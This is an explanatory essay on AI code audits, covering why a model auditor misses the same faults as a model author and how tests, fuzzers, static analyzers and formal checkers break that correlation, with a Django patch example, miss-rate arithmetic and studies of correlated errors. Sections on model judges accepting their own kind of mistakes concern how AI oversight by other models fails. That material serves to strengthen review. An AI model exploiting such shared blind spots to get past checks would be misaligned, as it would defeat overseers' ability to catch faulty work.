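# Grounding AI code audits in execution, tests and conventional analysis tools

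## What an AI code audit is and which independent checks can be added to it

An AI code audit is an examination of source code for faults by a language model or an agent built on one. Often another model wrote the code. Agents started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. If the auditing model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, it will miss them. One possible remedy is to add checks that do not depend on a model's reading of the code, such as running it.

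A small case from Django, a web framework written in Python, shows both the problem and the remedy. Django can print a year as two digits, and for years before 1000 it used to get this wrong. Sam, in *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000*, a ticket in the project's bug tracker, reported that the year 123 came out as "3", where Python's own date library and the language PHP both print "23". Two patches attempted a repair. Patch 1 pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two:

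```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

Patch 2 takes the remainder after division by 100 and pads that to two digits:

```
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) is a study of what agents can work out about code they cannot run. The researchers asked a model whether this pair of patches, known as django-13670, would produce the same test results. The model worked through the year 476, got "76" for both patches and answered that they were equivalent.

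They are not. The model treated `format` as Python's built-in function, but the file under repair defines its own `format` further down, a convenience function that takes a date. Python looks up a name in the module before the built-ins, so Patch 1 passes the integer 476 to the date function. That function interprets the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month and tries to read the integer's `day` attribute. Integers have no such attribute, so Python raises an AttributeError. Any call to the patched method fails, whatever the year, so running it once would have exposed the fault.

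An agent had written Patch 1, presumably under the same false belief about `format`, so this is a plausible example of a shared blind spot, a kind of fault that writer and checker both tend to miss.

Running the code was enough to reveal the exception here, but it wasn't necessary. Ugare and Chandra also had an agent fill in a template that required it to state what each patch does and trace each test through the source before reaching a conclusion. Using the template, the agent found the definition of `format` at line 340 and predicted the exception without running any of Django's code.

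Executing the audited code would have helped only if it ran in its original place in the repository. The agents in the study could run small standalone Python scripts, but not the repository itself. In such a script, Patch 1's expression returns "76" for the year 476, because outside Django's file the function name does refer to the built-in. That result would have supported the misreading.

### Terms

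The author is the model, agent or person that wrote the code, and the auditor is the model or agent that examines it. In pure model review, the auditor only reads, which includes opening and searching files, and reasons. In tool-grounded review, the auditor's judgments are tied to results from execution, tests or conventional analysis tools.

Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. Suppose a program has 20 faults and an auditor files 15 reports, 10 of them correct. The auditor's recall is 50% and its precision is about 67%. A tool that removes the five false reports would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 50%.

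Any check that runs code also needs an oracle, which decides whether the observed behaviour is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines a test oracle as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict for some behaviour. Some oracles come from a formal specification, and others are derived from a different artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. Barr and colleagues call a crash an implicit oracle, because recognising it as a fault requires no knowledge of what the program is for.

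An implicit oracle is enough to detect the Django fault in Patch 1, because the patch raises an exception. The original Django bug printed "3" without raising one, so Sam needed Python and PHP as reference programs to show that the output was wrong.

Oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes misses, where a tester believes a faulty program passed, from false alarms, where a tester believes a correct program failed.

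### Five checks

**Running the code** on a chosen input shows what the program does with that input in that environment. The oracle is an exception or crash or, if neither occurs, the judgment of whoever inspects the output. A run provides no evidence about untried inputs, and plausible but wrong output can go unnoticed. Someone also has to install the program's dependencies and isolate it from anything it might damage, which is why Ugare and Chandra see value in checks that avoid execution.

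**A test suite** is a stored collection of runs whose expected results are written as assertions, which serve as the oracle. Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent when the same tests pass and fail under each. For django-13670, a test on years before 1000 passes under one patch and fails under the other. If no test had called the two-digit format, the patches would have counted as equivalent even though one is broken for every date. A suite can't detect errors in behaviour it doesn't test, and an assertion with the wrong expected value lets incorrect behaviour pass.

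**A fuzzer** runs the program on generated inputs, often hundreds or thousands a second, looking for crashes or broken assertions. It usually works with a sanitizer, instrumentation that makes a running program report errors such as reading memory outside a buffer. Together they have an implicit oracle, so they need no description of what the program is for. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Little CMS, a colour-management library. The library accepts a crafted colour profile that declares 13 channels for a colour space that has one. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, reports nothing at this point, because the mismatched counts are ordinary integers in memory. It reports an error only when the library later loops 13 times over a four-byte buffer and reads out of bounds. The fuzzer therefore exposes the mistake only if an input gets past several narrow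 conditions and reaches that read.

Many faults survive years of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a multimedia framework in which a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities after seven years of continuous fuzzing. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of its code. A fuzzer can also run the faulty code without triggering the fault. In another GitHub example, a fuzzer executed a web-server function 1,910 times but never tried a padding of exactly 4,312 bytes, the one value that makes the function divide by zero. One overflow in the libxml2 library needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, but common fuzzers cap inputs at around a megabyte. Without an assertion to check the output, a fuzzer could run indefinitely on Django's original bug and miss it, because printing "3" doesn't cause a crash.

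**A static analyzer** searches code by fixed rules without running it. Common examples are CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer. A typical rule flags any path along which outside input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. The rule serves as the oracle, so the tool misses faults that no rule describes, including most departures from what the program was meant to do. Because it does not run the code, it may also flag paths that no real execution can take. Many analyzers have a rule against redefining built-in names, which would flag the local `format` in Django's date file before anyone wrote either patch. That warning would be a useful hint to an auditor, but it would not show that Patch 1 fails.

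**A formal checker** mechanically verifies that code satisfies a formal specification. If the check succeeds, the result holds for every input the specification covers, including the padding of 4,312 bytes. The specification is the oracle, so the checker cannot detect errors in the specification or violations of requirements it omits. For example, a proof that Django's method always returns two digits would also succeed if the method returned "00" for every year.

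Formal checking requires translating the code and the rules of its language into a formal model. Ugare and Chandra judge this impractical for arbitrary repository code that spans several frameworks and languages. In the Django case, the formal model would have to include Python's order of name lookup, which is the rule the language model missed. If the formal model got that rule wrong, the checker could prove the same incorrect conclusion.

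### Where a model still enters

Even with these checks, the audit still involves the model, which usually chooses some of the inputs, writes some of the test oracles and interprets the results. Its blind spots can affect each of these steps.

The choice of inputs is probably the least worrying when a fuzzer is used. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that six of the seven finalists used models to write Python scripts that generated starting inputs for their fuzzers. The fuzzer then alters those inputs at random, so a poor choice by the model slows the search but doesn't limit it to those inputs. Hand-picked tests lack this random variation, so an unusual case that the model misses is never run.

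Oracles need more care, because running code can expose a shared mistake about what the code does but not, by itself, one about what the code should do. Suppose the model that misread `format` had written a test for Patch 1, expecting "76" for the year 476. That expected value depends on what the method is for, not on how Python finds names, so the test would have failed and exposed the model's error. But if author and auditor both believed that the year 123 should print as "3", the auditor's test would assert "3", the old code would pass, and the result would only make them more confident in their mistake. Exposing that mistake requires an oracle from another source, such as the PHP behavior that Sam compared with Django's.

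The results of these checks still need interpretation, because a crash may lie in the test scaffolding and a static analyzer's alert may be false. The AI Cyber Challenge made this a separate task. The systems received static-analyzer reports, each naming a file, a region of code and a type of weakness, and had to judge whether each report was valid. Zhang and colleagues found that two finalists, Atlantis and Buttercup, accepted a report only if it matched a crash they had already produced. Two others, Artiphishell and Lacrosse, also used tools but let a model make the final judgment.

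### Confirmation and independent search

The most important distinction is between confirmation, where the auditor uses a tool to test a fault it already suspects, and independent search, where the tool looks for faults the auditor does not suspect. In confirmation, the auditor reads the code, flags a line, constructs an input that should trigger the fault and runs the program. If the program fails as predicted, the input is a proof of vulnerability, the AI Cyber Challenge's term for an input that triggers abnormal execution such as a crash. If nothing happens, the auditor can drop the report. Confirmation therefore mainly raises precision by removing false alarms, while independent search mainly raises recall.

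Luo and colleagues write Π(*i*) for what the program does on input *i* and Π̂(*i*) for what the auditor infers it does. An agent that runs code only to check suspected bugs replaces Π̂(*i*) with Π(*i*) only for the suspect inputs. Its inferences about all other inputs go untested, and the bugs it misses are among those inputs. In the Little CMS example, the function that guards against mismatched colour formats has a wildcard branch that returns true without comparing anything. An agent that reads this function and wrongly concludes that the channel counts must agree judges the code secure, and because it has flagged nothing there, it doesn't run the code to check.

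The same was true of the Django model. Once it had classified the patches as equivalent, it had no suspected fault to confirm, so being able to run the repository would have helped only if something had prompted it to run the tests anyway.

In practice the two uses overlap. A run that tests one suspicion can reveal something unexpected, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that concrete executions keep refining an agent's view of the program. Confirmation can also reduce recall. If every report in an audit must include a proof of vulnerability, real faults that the model found but could not trigger will be discarded. Zhang and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that are obvious to identify but hard to reach with an input, and three of the finalist systems would submit patches for suspected faults without such proof.

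A second model could in principle do the independent searching. Luo and colleagues reject this option because, they argue, a model used as validator "shares the same blind spots" as the first. They assume this rather than measure it, and how much any shared blind spots matter depends on how strongly the two models' errors correlate.

Whether a tool confirms or searches depends on how the audit uses it. A fuzzer confirms when it targets a line the model has flagged, and searches when it runs on the whole program. A static analyzer that scans all the code before the model reads it is also searching, but if the model then sorts the alerts, it can dismiss a correct alert about code it already considers sound, and the fault goes unreported.

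## Theory: when a second check removes errors and when it repeats them

Suppose an auditor misses 40% of the faults in a program and a second check misses 50%. Together they miss 20%, the product of the two rates, only if the faults the auditor misses are, on average, as hard for the second check as the rest. More than 20% get through if both tend to miss the same faults, and fewer if the second check tends to catch the ones the auditor misses.

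### The joint miss rate

For a fault x, let a(x) be the probability that check A misses it and b(x) the probability that check B misses it. These are probabilities because a model can give different answers about the same code, and a fuzzer generates its inputs partly at random. The averages of a(x) and b(x) over all faults, E[a] and E[b], are the overall miss rates of the two checks.

Assume that the two misses are independent once the fault is given. That is, for any particular fault, the fact that A missed it on this occasion does not change the chance that B will. Both then miss x with probability a(x)b(x). The joint miss rate is the average of that product, and the definition of covariance splits it into two terms:

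E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b)

The naive estimate is E[a]E[b]. The covariance corrects it upwards if the same faults tend to be hard for both checks, and downwards if faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Running check A twice amounts to setting b equal to a:

E[a²] = E[a]² + Var(a)

Variance is never negative, so a repeated check always leaves at least as many faults as multiplying the miss rates would predict. The two figures agree only if every fault is equally hard for that check to find. Intuitively, a fault that survived one reading is probably one that readings tend to miss.

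*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives these results for reviewing and testing a single program. It adapts earlier work on a different problem, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions masks individual errors. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such versions tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. For a flight control system, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one team may then be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues concede that negative covariance may be unlikely for program versions, but they consider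 real benefits more plausible for fault-finding techniques.

The assumption of independence for a given fault is weaker than it may appear, because it still allows correlated errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a common baseline for programs run on the same tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures by chance. If each fails 20 of 100 tests, the expected overlap is 4. But if all the failures fall among 40 hard tests, and each program independently fails each of those half the time, the expected overlap is 10, even though the programs have no flaw in common. Nogueira and colleagues recognise this problem and analyse edge cases separately from ordinary tests.

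A fault that both checks miss gets through the audit regardless of why they miss it, but the reason affects the remedy. The audit needs a stronger check if the fault is hard for every check, and a check other than a language model if the fault is hard only for language models.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 faults, 50 are visible when reading the code and 50 appear only on rare inputs. A model misses 10% of the visible faults and 70% of the rare-input faults, or 40% overall. A fuzzer misses 80% of the visible faults and 20% of the rare-input faults, or 50% overall, so it is the weaker check on its own. It may miss so many visible faults because most of them produce wrong output without a crash.

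| Checks | Visible faults missed (of 50) | Rare-input faults missed (of 50) | Total missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model once | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Fuzzer once | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model twice | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Fuzzer twice | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Model and fuzzer | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The first model pass leaves 40 faults, 35 of which are triggered only by rare inputs. A second model pass tends to miss the same faults and still leaves 25. Running the fuzzer instead finds 28 of the 35 and leaves 11 faults in total. In the formulas, two model passes miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 25%, where 0.09 is the variance, and one model pass plus the fuzzer misses 0.20 − 0.09 = 11%, where −0.09 is the covariance. The model would need five passes to do better than one pass plus the fuzzer, since four still leave 12%.

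Even this calculation favors repetition, because it assumes the model has a fresh 30% chance of finding each rare-input fault every time it reads the code. Suppose instead that the model always misses the same 40 faults and always finds the other 60. One pass still misses 40%, and further passes find nothing more. Adding the fuzzer still reduces the share missed to 11%, provided it finds the same proportion of the 35 rare-input faults the model always misses as of the 15 the model always finds.

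A miss rate from a single pass cannot distinguish these two situations. Telling them apart requires running the same auditor repeatedly on the same known faults and checking whether it misses different ones each time. If it does, more passes are a reasonable use of money; otherwise they mostly add false confidence.

### When repeating the better check wins

Expanding (a − b)² gives another way to write the joint miss rate:

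E[ab] = ½(E[a²] + E[b²]) − ½E[(a − b)²]

The first part is the average of what two runs of A and two runs of B would miss. The second part measures how differently the two checks perform across faults, using the mean squared difference that Littlewood and colleagues use to measure diversity. This part can't be negative, so a mixture never does worse than the worse of the two repetitions. If two runs of A are as good as two runs of B, the mixture beats both, unless A and B are equally likely to miss any given fault. When several techniques are interchangeable in this sense, it is best to spread the effort across them as evenly as possible.

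Combining two different checks can still miss more faults than running the better one twice. If the fuzzer in the example were a poor one that missed 95% of the visible faults and 65% of the rare-input ones, its covariance with the model would still be negative, because it does better on the rare-input faults, where the model does worse. But the pair would miss 27.5% of the faults, against 25% for two model passes. Negative covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a tool is the best use of effort. It also isn't necessary, since a mixture can beat repeating the better check with a slightly positive covariance if both checks are good enough.

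The comparison also depends on what counts as one unit of each check. An hour and a week of fuzzing have different miss rates, and neither has an obvious equivalent in model passes. The comparison depends on how faults are weighted, too. The example counts every fault equally, but Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas hold if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. A technique that finds many faults may do little for reliability if those faults almost never cause failures in use.

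### Confirmation follows different arithmetic

The joint miss rate applies when a fault counts as found if either check finds it. That is how independent search works. In confirmation, the audit reports a fault only if the model suspects it and the tool then reproduces it. If r(x) is the probability that reproduction fails for a real fault the model suspects, the chance of missing that fault is

a(x) + (1 − a(x))r(x)

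which is never less than a(x), however good the tool is.

A reproduction step improves precision but can lower recall. Suppose a model flags 100 suspected faults, of which 20 are real, and the reproduction step keeps 15 of the real ones and 2 of the false ones. Precision rises from 20% to 88% (15 of 17), but the audit loses a quarter of the real faults it had found. If the program contained 30 faults in all, recall falls from 67% to 50%.

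This may be a good trade. A maintainer can check 17 reports in an afternoon, but probably not 100. The audit can also keep the 83 rejected suspicions in a separate list instead of deleting them, although only 5 (6%) are real and few people would read that far. Independent search has the opposite drawback, because it adds the tool's false alarms to the model's. An audit that uses a tool both ways can improve both precision and recall, but a single before-and-after score will not show which use produced the gain.

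### What experiments on people found

Researchers compared reading code with running it long before language models existed. Littlewood and colleagues estimated a(x) and b(x) from an experiment on railway signalling software that psychologists had run before the probability model existed. Of the 88 computer science students recruited, half learned to check code by reading it and half learned to test it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each examined two simulated signalling programs, each seeded with eight faults that either method could in principle detect. The share of checkers who missed a fault estimates a(x), and the share of testers who missed it estimates b(x).

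The difficulties differed sharply for some faults. One fault in the second program escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. The formulas give these joint miss rates:

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
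| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Pairing one checker with one tester missed the fewest faults in both programs, even though testers did worse than checkers on average. This was true in Program 1 even though the covariance was slightly positive. Replacing one of two checkers with a tester removes about a fifth of the remaining misses, compared with more than half in the fuzzer example. These joint rates are calculated rather than observed. Nobody performed both tasks, so the experiment could not test whether misses are independent for a given fault.

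One group of faults resembles a shared blind spot. Signalling engineers follow a rule to translate the track layout into machine-readable labels. In fieldwork, they made mistakes both when writing labels and when independently checking labels written by others. In the experiment, checkers missed 70% of the faults involving this rule and 33% of the other faults. Testers, who ran the program, missed 29% of the faults involving the rule and 55% of the others. Running the program helped most on the faults where the human author and the human reader were prone to the same error.

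The best-known comparison of reading and testing is less favourable to testing. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which became a journal article in 1987, studied 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The material was four small programs, of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults between them. Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program:

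- In code reading, participants worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, concentrating on boundary values, and ran the program without seeing its source.
- In structural testing, they read the source and chose inputs that would execute every statement.

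The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They also found about 1.5 more faults per hour by reading than with the testing techniques. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and structural testing did worse. The second group showed no significant difference between the techniques.

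The two methods also differed in the kinds of fault they found. Reading found 47% of interface faults, where a module makes a wrong assumption about something outside it, and functional testing found 31%. The Django patch that passes an integer to a function expecting a date would count as an interface fault. Functional testing found 67% of control faults, which send execution down the wrong path, and reading found 43%. This is only a weak form of the complementary pattern that makes a mixture valuable, because reading was about equally good at both kinds of fault. Covariance requires both checks to vary, so across these two classes it is close to zero.

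Testers who executed the code also had to choose inputs that exposed its faults and then notice those faults in the output. Their inputs executed 97% of statements on average and made 68% of the faults visible, but the testers noticed only 70% of the visible faults.

Other experiments ranked the techniques differently. The survey *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes a 1976 study by Hetzel in which reading did worse than testing, and a 1978 study by Myers of 59 IBM developers that found no significant difference in effectiveness. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight replications with students, in which the two testing techniques scored 79% and 78% and reading scored 47%. Part of that gap comes from the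 scoring, which gave testers credit for any test case that exposed the fault, even if they didn't notice it, but gave readers credit only if they reported the fault. If these testers overlooked visible faults as often as Basili and Selby's did, counting only the faults they noticed would lower the 79% to about 56%.

Juristo and colleagues also found that the same type of fault behaved differently from one program to the next, so broad labels such as "control" or "initialization" may not predict covariance well. Juristo and colleagues still recommend combining reading with testing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997), a replication with 47 students, found that the techniques were about equally effective alone and much more effective together. However, using two techniques takes more work than using one, so this result doesn't show that combining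 different techniques is better than repeating the same one. The railway data address that question more directly because they compare pairs with pairs.

### How correlation returns

A fuzzer and a language model fail for different reasons, so there is a good case for expecting low or negative covariance between them. The case weakens when a model supplies part of the second check. Two things can then go wrong. The model's weaknesses can make b(x) high for the same faults as a(x), which raises the covariance. Or a particular mistake can carry over from one check to the other, as when an agent concludes that a function is safe and then writes tests for it in the same session. That violates the independence assumption and adds a third term:

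P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b) + E[c]

where c(x) is the covariance between the two misses on the fault x itself. The railway researchers met this problem in the field. At the contractors' sites, checking and testing were not independent of each other in practice, which was one reason for moving to a controlled experiment.

The second check's errors can again become correlated with the model's if both rely on the same specification, or if the model chooses the inputs, writes the oracle, or triages the tool's output.

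A **shared specification** can mislead every check that relies on it to define correct behaviour. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment found that programs people wrote independently from one specification failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and traced many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having no specification can be worse, because an auditor that infers the code's purpose from the code itself may treat a fault as intended behaviour.

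**Model-chosen inputs** can miss the same faults as the model's reading. Inputs chosen by people have gaps too. Lott and Rombach report that experienced developers in Myers's experiment largely ignored unconventional inputs. In the worked example, suppose that hand-picked tests replace the fuzzer and miss 10% of visible faults and 70% of rare-input faults, just as reading does. Reading plus testing then misses 25% of all faults, the same as reading twice, even though the tests run the code.

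A test can trigger a fault without detecting it if its **model-written oracle**, the assertion that checks the result, is wrong. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), a study of model-written tests, counts a fault as triggered if a test makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct reference program. It counts the fault as detected only if the test also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference. The gap between the two counts comes from wrong assertions. For example, if a test triggers a fault 80% of the time but its assertion is right in only half of those cases, it detects the fault 40% of the time. Wrong assertions do the most damage when they concern the same behaviour that the program's author got wrong.

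**Model triage of tool output** can discard a fault that the tool has already found. Some evidence for this comes from outside code auditing. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares a deterministic checker with two language-model judges given the same evidence about research claims, some of it containing seeded faults. On the cases that both judges completed, one detected 307 of 484 faults and the other 318, and neither matched the checker overall. Both sometimes declared that a property held even though the evidence listed a counterexample. But all three methods found all three faults in a small set of cases based on executed code, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to ordinary crash reports.

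Triage errors can matter even if they are not very common. In the worked example, the fuzzer finds 29 of the 40 faults that the model missed on reading. If the model then dismisses half of the reports of those 29 faults, the combined miss rate rises from 11% to 25.5%, which is slightly worse than having the model read the code twice without the fuzzer.

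## Experiments measuring how often models fail in the same places

The theory leaves open how strongly the errors of real programmers and real models correlate. Knight and Leveson reported the classic measurement for human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working without discussing the task, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program. The program determines from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It evaluates 15 conditions on the positions of the points and returns 241 results. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student. It then ran on a million random inputs alongside a reference program, which served as the oracle.

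The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those inputs.

To judge whether 1,255 is a lot, Knight and Leveson worked out how many coincidences chance would produce. If version i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs and the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none, exactly one, or more than one of them fails on a given input are

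P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With T inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is T·P₂₊. The test statistic z is the distance between the observed number K and that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (K − T·P₂₊) / √(T·P₂₊(1 − P₂₊))

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) recalculates the expected number as 127, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 and a z of about 100. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33. Shape of Code points out that the normal approximation behind z is poor when failures are very rare, but z is too far above the threshold here for that to matter.

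A large z doesn't by itself show that two programs contain the same mistake, because inputs that are hard for every version also raise it. The faults themselves are better evidence. Knight and Leveson found 45, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs because of this and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In another case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers at limited precision. Each of those programs failed on between 71 and 206 inputs, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. So a count of coincident failures can also understate how many mistakes programmers share.

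### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs. The independence formula predicts 115.36 coincident failures, but the experiment produced 429 (z = 29.20).

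The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and that two other programs share the remaining ten. The 18 include programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, written by different agents. The cause appears to be a single geometry mistake. Two of the conditions check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 5 and the circle through all three has radius 13. A program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

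Ambiguous text explains little of this. The specification clearly asks whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle". Ron and colleagues trace only the failures on two other conditions to an ambiguity. For those conditions, the specification lets programmers measure an angle in either direction, and the two methods can give different results in borderline cases when numbers are compared to six digits. Knight and Leveson, who had rewritten their specification after an earlier experiment exposed unclear passages, concluded that ambiguity caused none of their common faults. In both experiments, the programmers mostly shared a misunderstanding of geometry or numerical precision, which a clearer specification might not have prevented.

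The acceptance tests did not remove the circle fault either, even though they ran the code. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. The larger campaign exposed the fault because it used both many more inputs and a correct reference program. If it had only compared the agents' programs with each other, any two of the 18 would have agreed on the wrong answer.

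Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about using several programs together. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and combined the outputs of each group by voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Voting helps, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Voting can't correct the circle fault when two of the three programs have it. This happens in 5,406 groups, or 31%, and each of them fails on all 419 inputs. Choosing a good model would have worked better here, since none of the 11 admitted programs by OpenAI's Codex failed. That may be luck, though, because there was only one program per configuration and a single specification.

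### Other tasks and newer models

One specification with an awkward geometry problem could be a special case. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. Contest problems have precise statements and one correct behaviour, so ambiguity should matter less than it does in ordinary software.

They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivers. For a group of programs, the headroom is the gap between the average reliability of its members and the reliability the group would reach if their failures were independent. Effectiveness is the share of that headroom that voting actually gains:

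effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if independent − average reliability alone)

Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the share of the possible gain was only 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Mixing models raised it to 0.44, a much bigger difference than mixing languages or prompts made. The best pairing of models reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

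No combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. The models also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of maximum size, than on ordinary tests. An auditor would most want a second check on those edge cases.

Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Failure patterns can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are.

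Most of these models were small or fairly old by late 2026, but newer ones also fail together. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 successive changes to real Python projects. If the agents' failures were independent, all ten would be expected to fail on the first attempt in fewer than one chain. They all failed in about 45 chains (16%), and none failed in another 16%. A stronger model completed the same requests as a weaker one, plus some others. Some requests may be hard for any programmer, so these results don't prove a weakness peculiar to language models.

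### From shared faults to shared misses

All these experiments tested models on writing code, but an audit involves reading it, and a model might well recognise in someone else's program a mistake it would have made itself. Low gains from voting also do not rule out a useful second reviewer, because a vote needs a majority to be right, whereas an audit can catch a fault that only one reviewer reports.

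In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture, so two strong models from different companies can still have highly correlated errors.

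If a model grades an answer by comparing it with the one it would have given, it accepts every mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure of similarity and reports the same trend, with mistakes becoming more alike as models become more capable.

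Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers to an exam question are more plausible than others, so models can be expected to agree more often than random choice would predict. Where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Nogueira and colleagues also found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, they measured whether two programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match. It is probably too early to say that better models always give each other worse second opinions.

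Later studies of models as judges express the correlation as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their agreement carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.51. It also compared two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model lowered the correlation by a third or more but left most of it in place. Neither study was about code, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an auditor should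 expect.

### Two reviews of the same code

A more direct test is to plant errors and see which reviewers find them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 short pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each, for a total of 150. Ten of the pieces were Python code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed all the pieces in fresh sessions.

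Song measured overlap by dividing the number of errors both reviews found by the number at least one found. Two sessions of Claude overlapped by 52.2% on average. Claude overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46.1% and with the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36.5%. A weak reviewer that finds few errors can also lower the overlap, so a lower figure isn't always a good sign.

The number of errors a pair finds matters more. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), and one by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Claude's review missed 94 and GPT-5.4's missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 54 (94 × 86 / 150).

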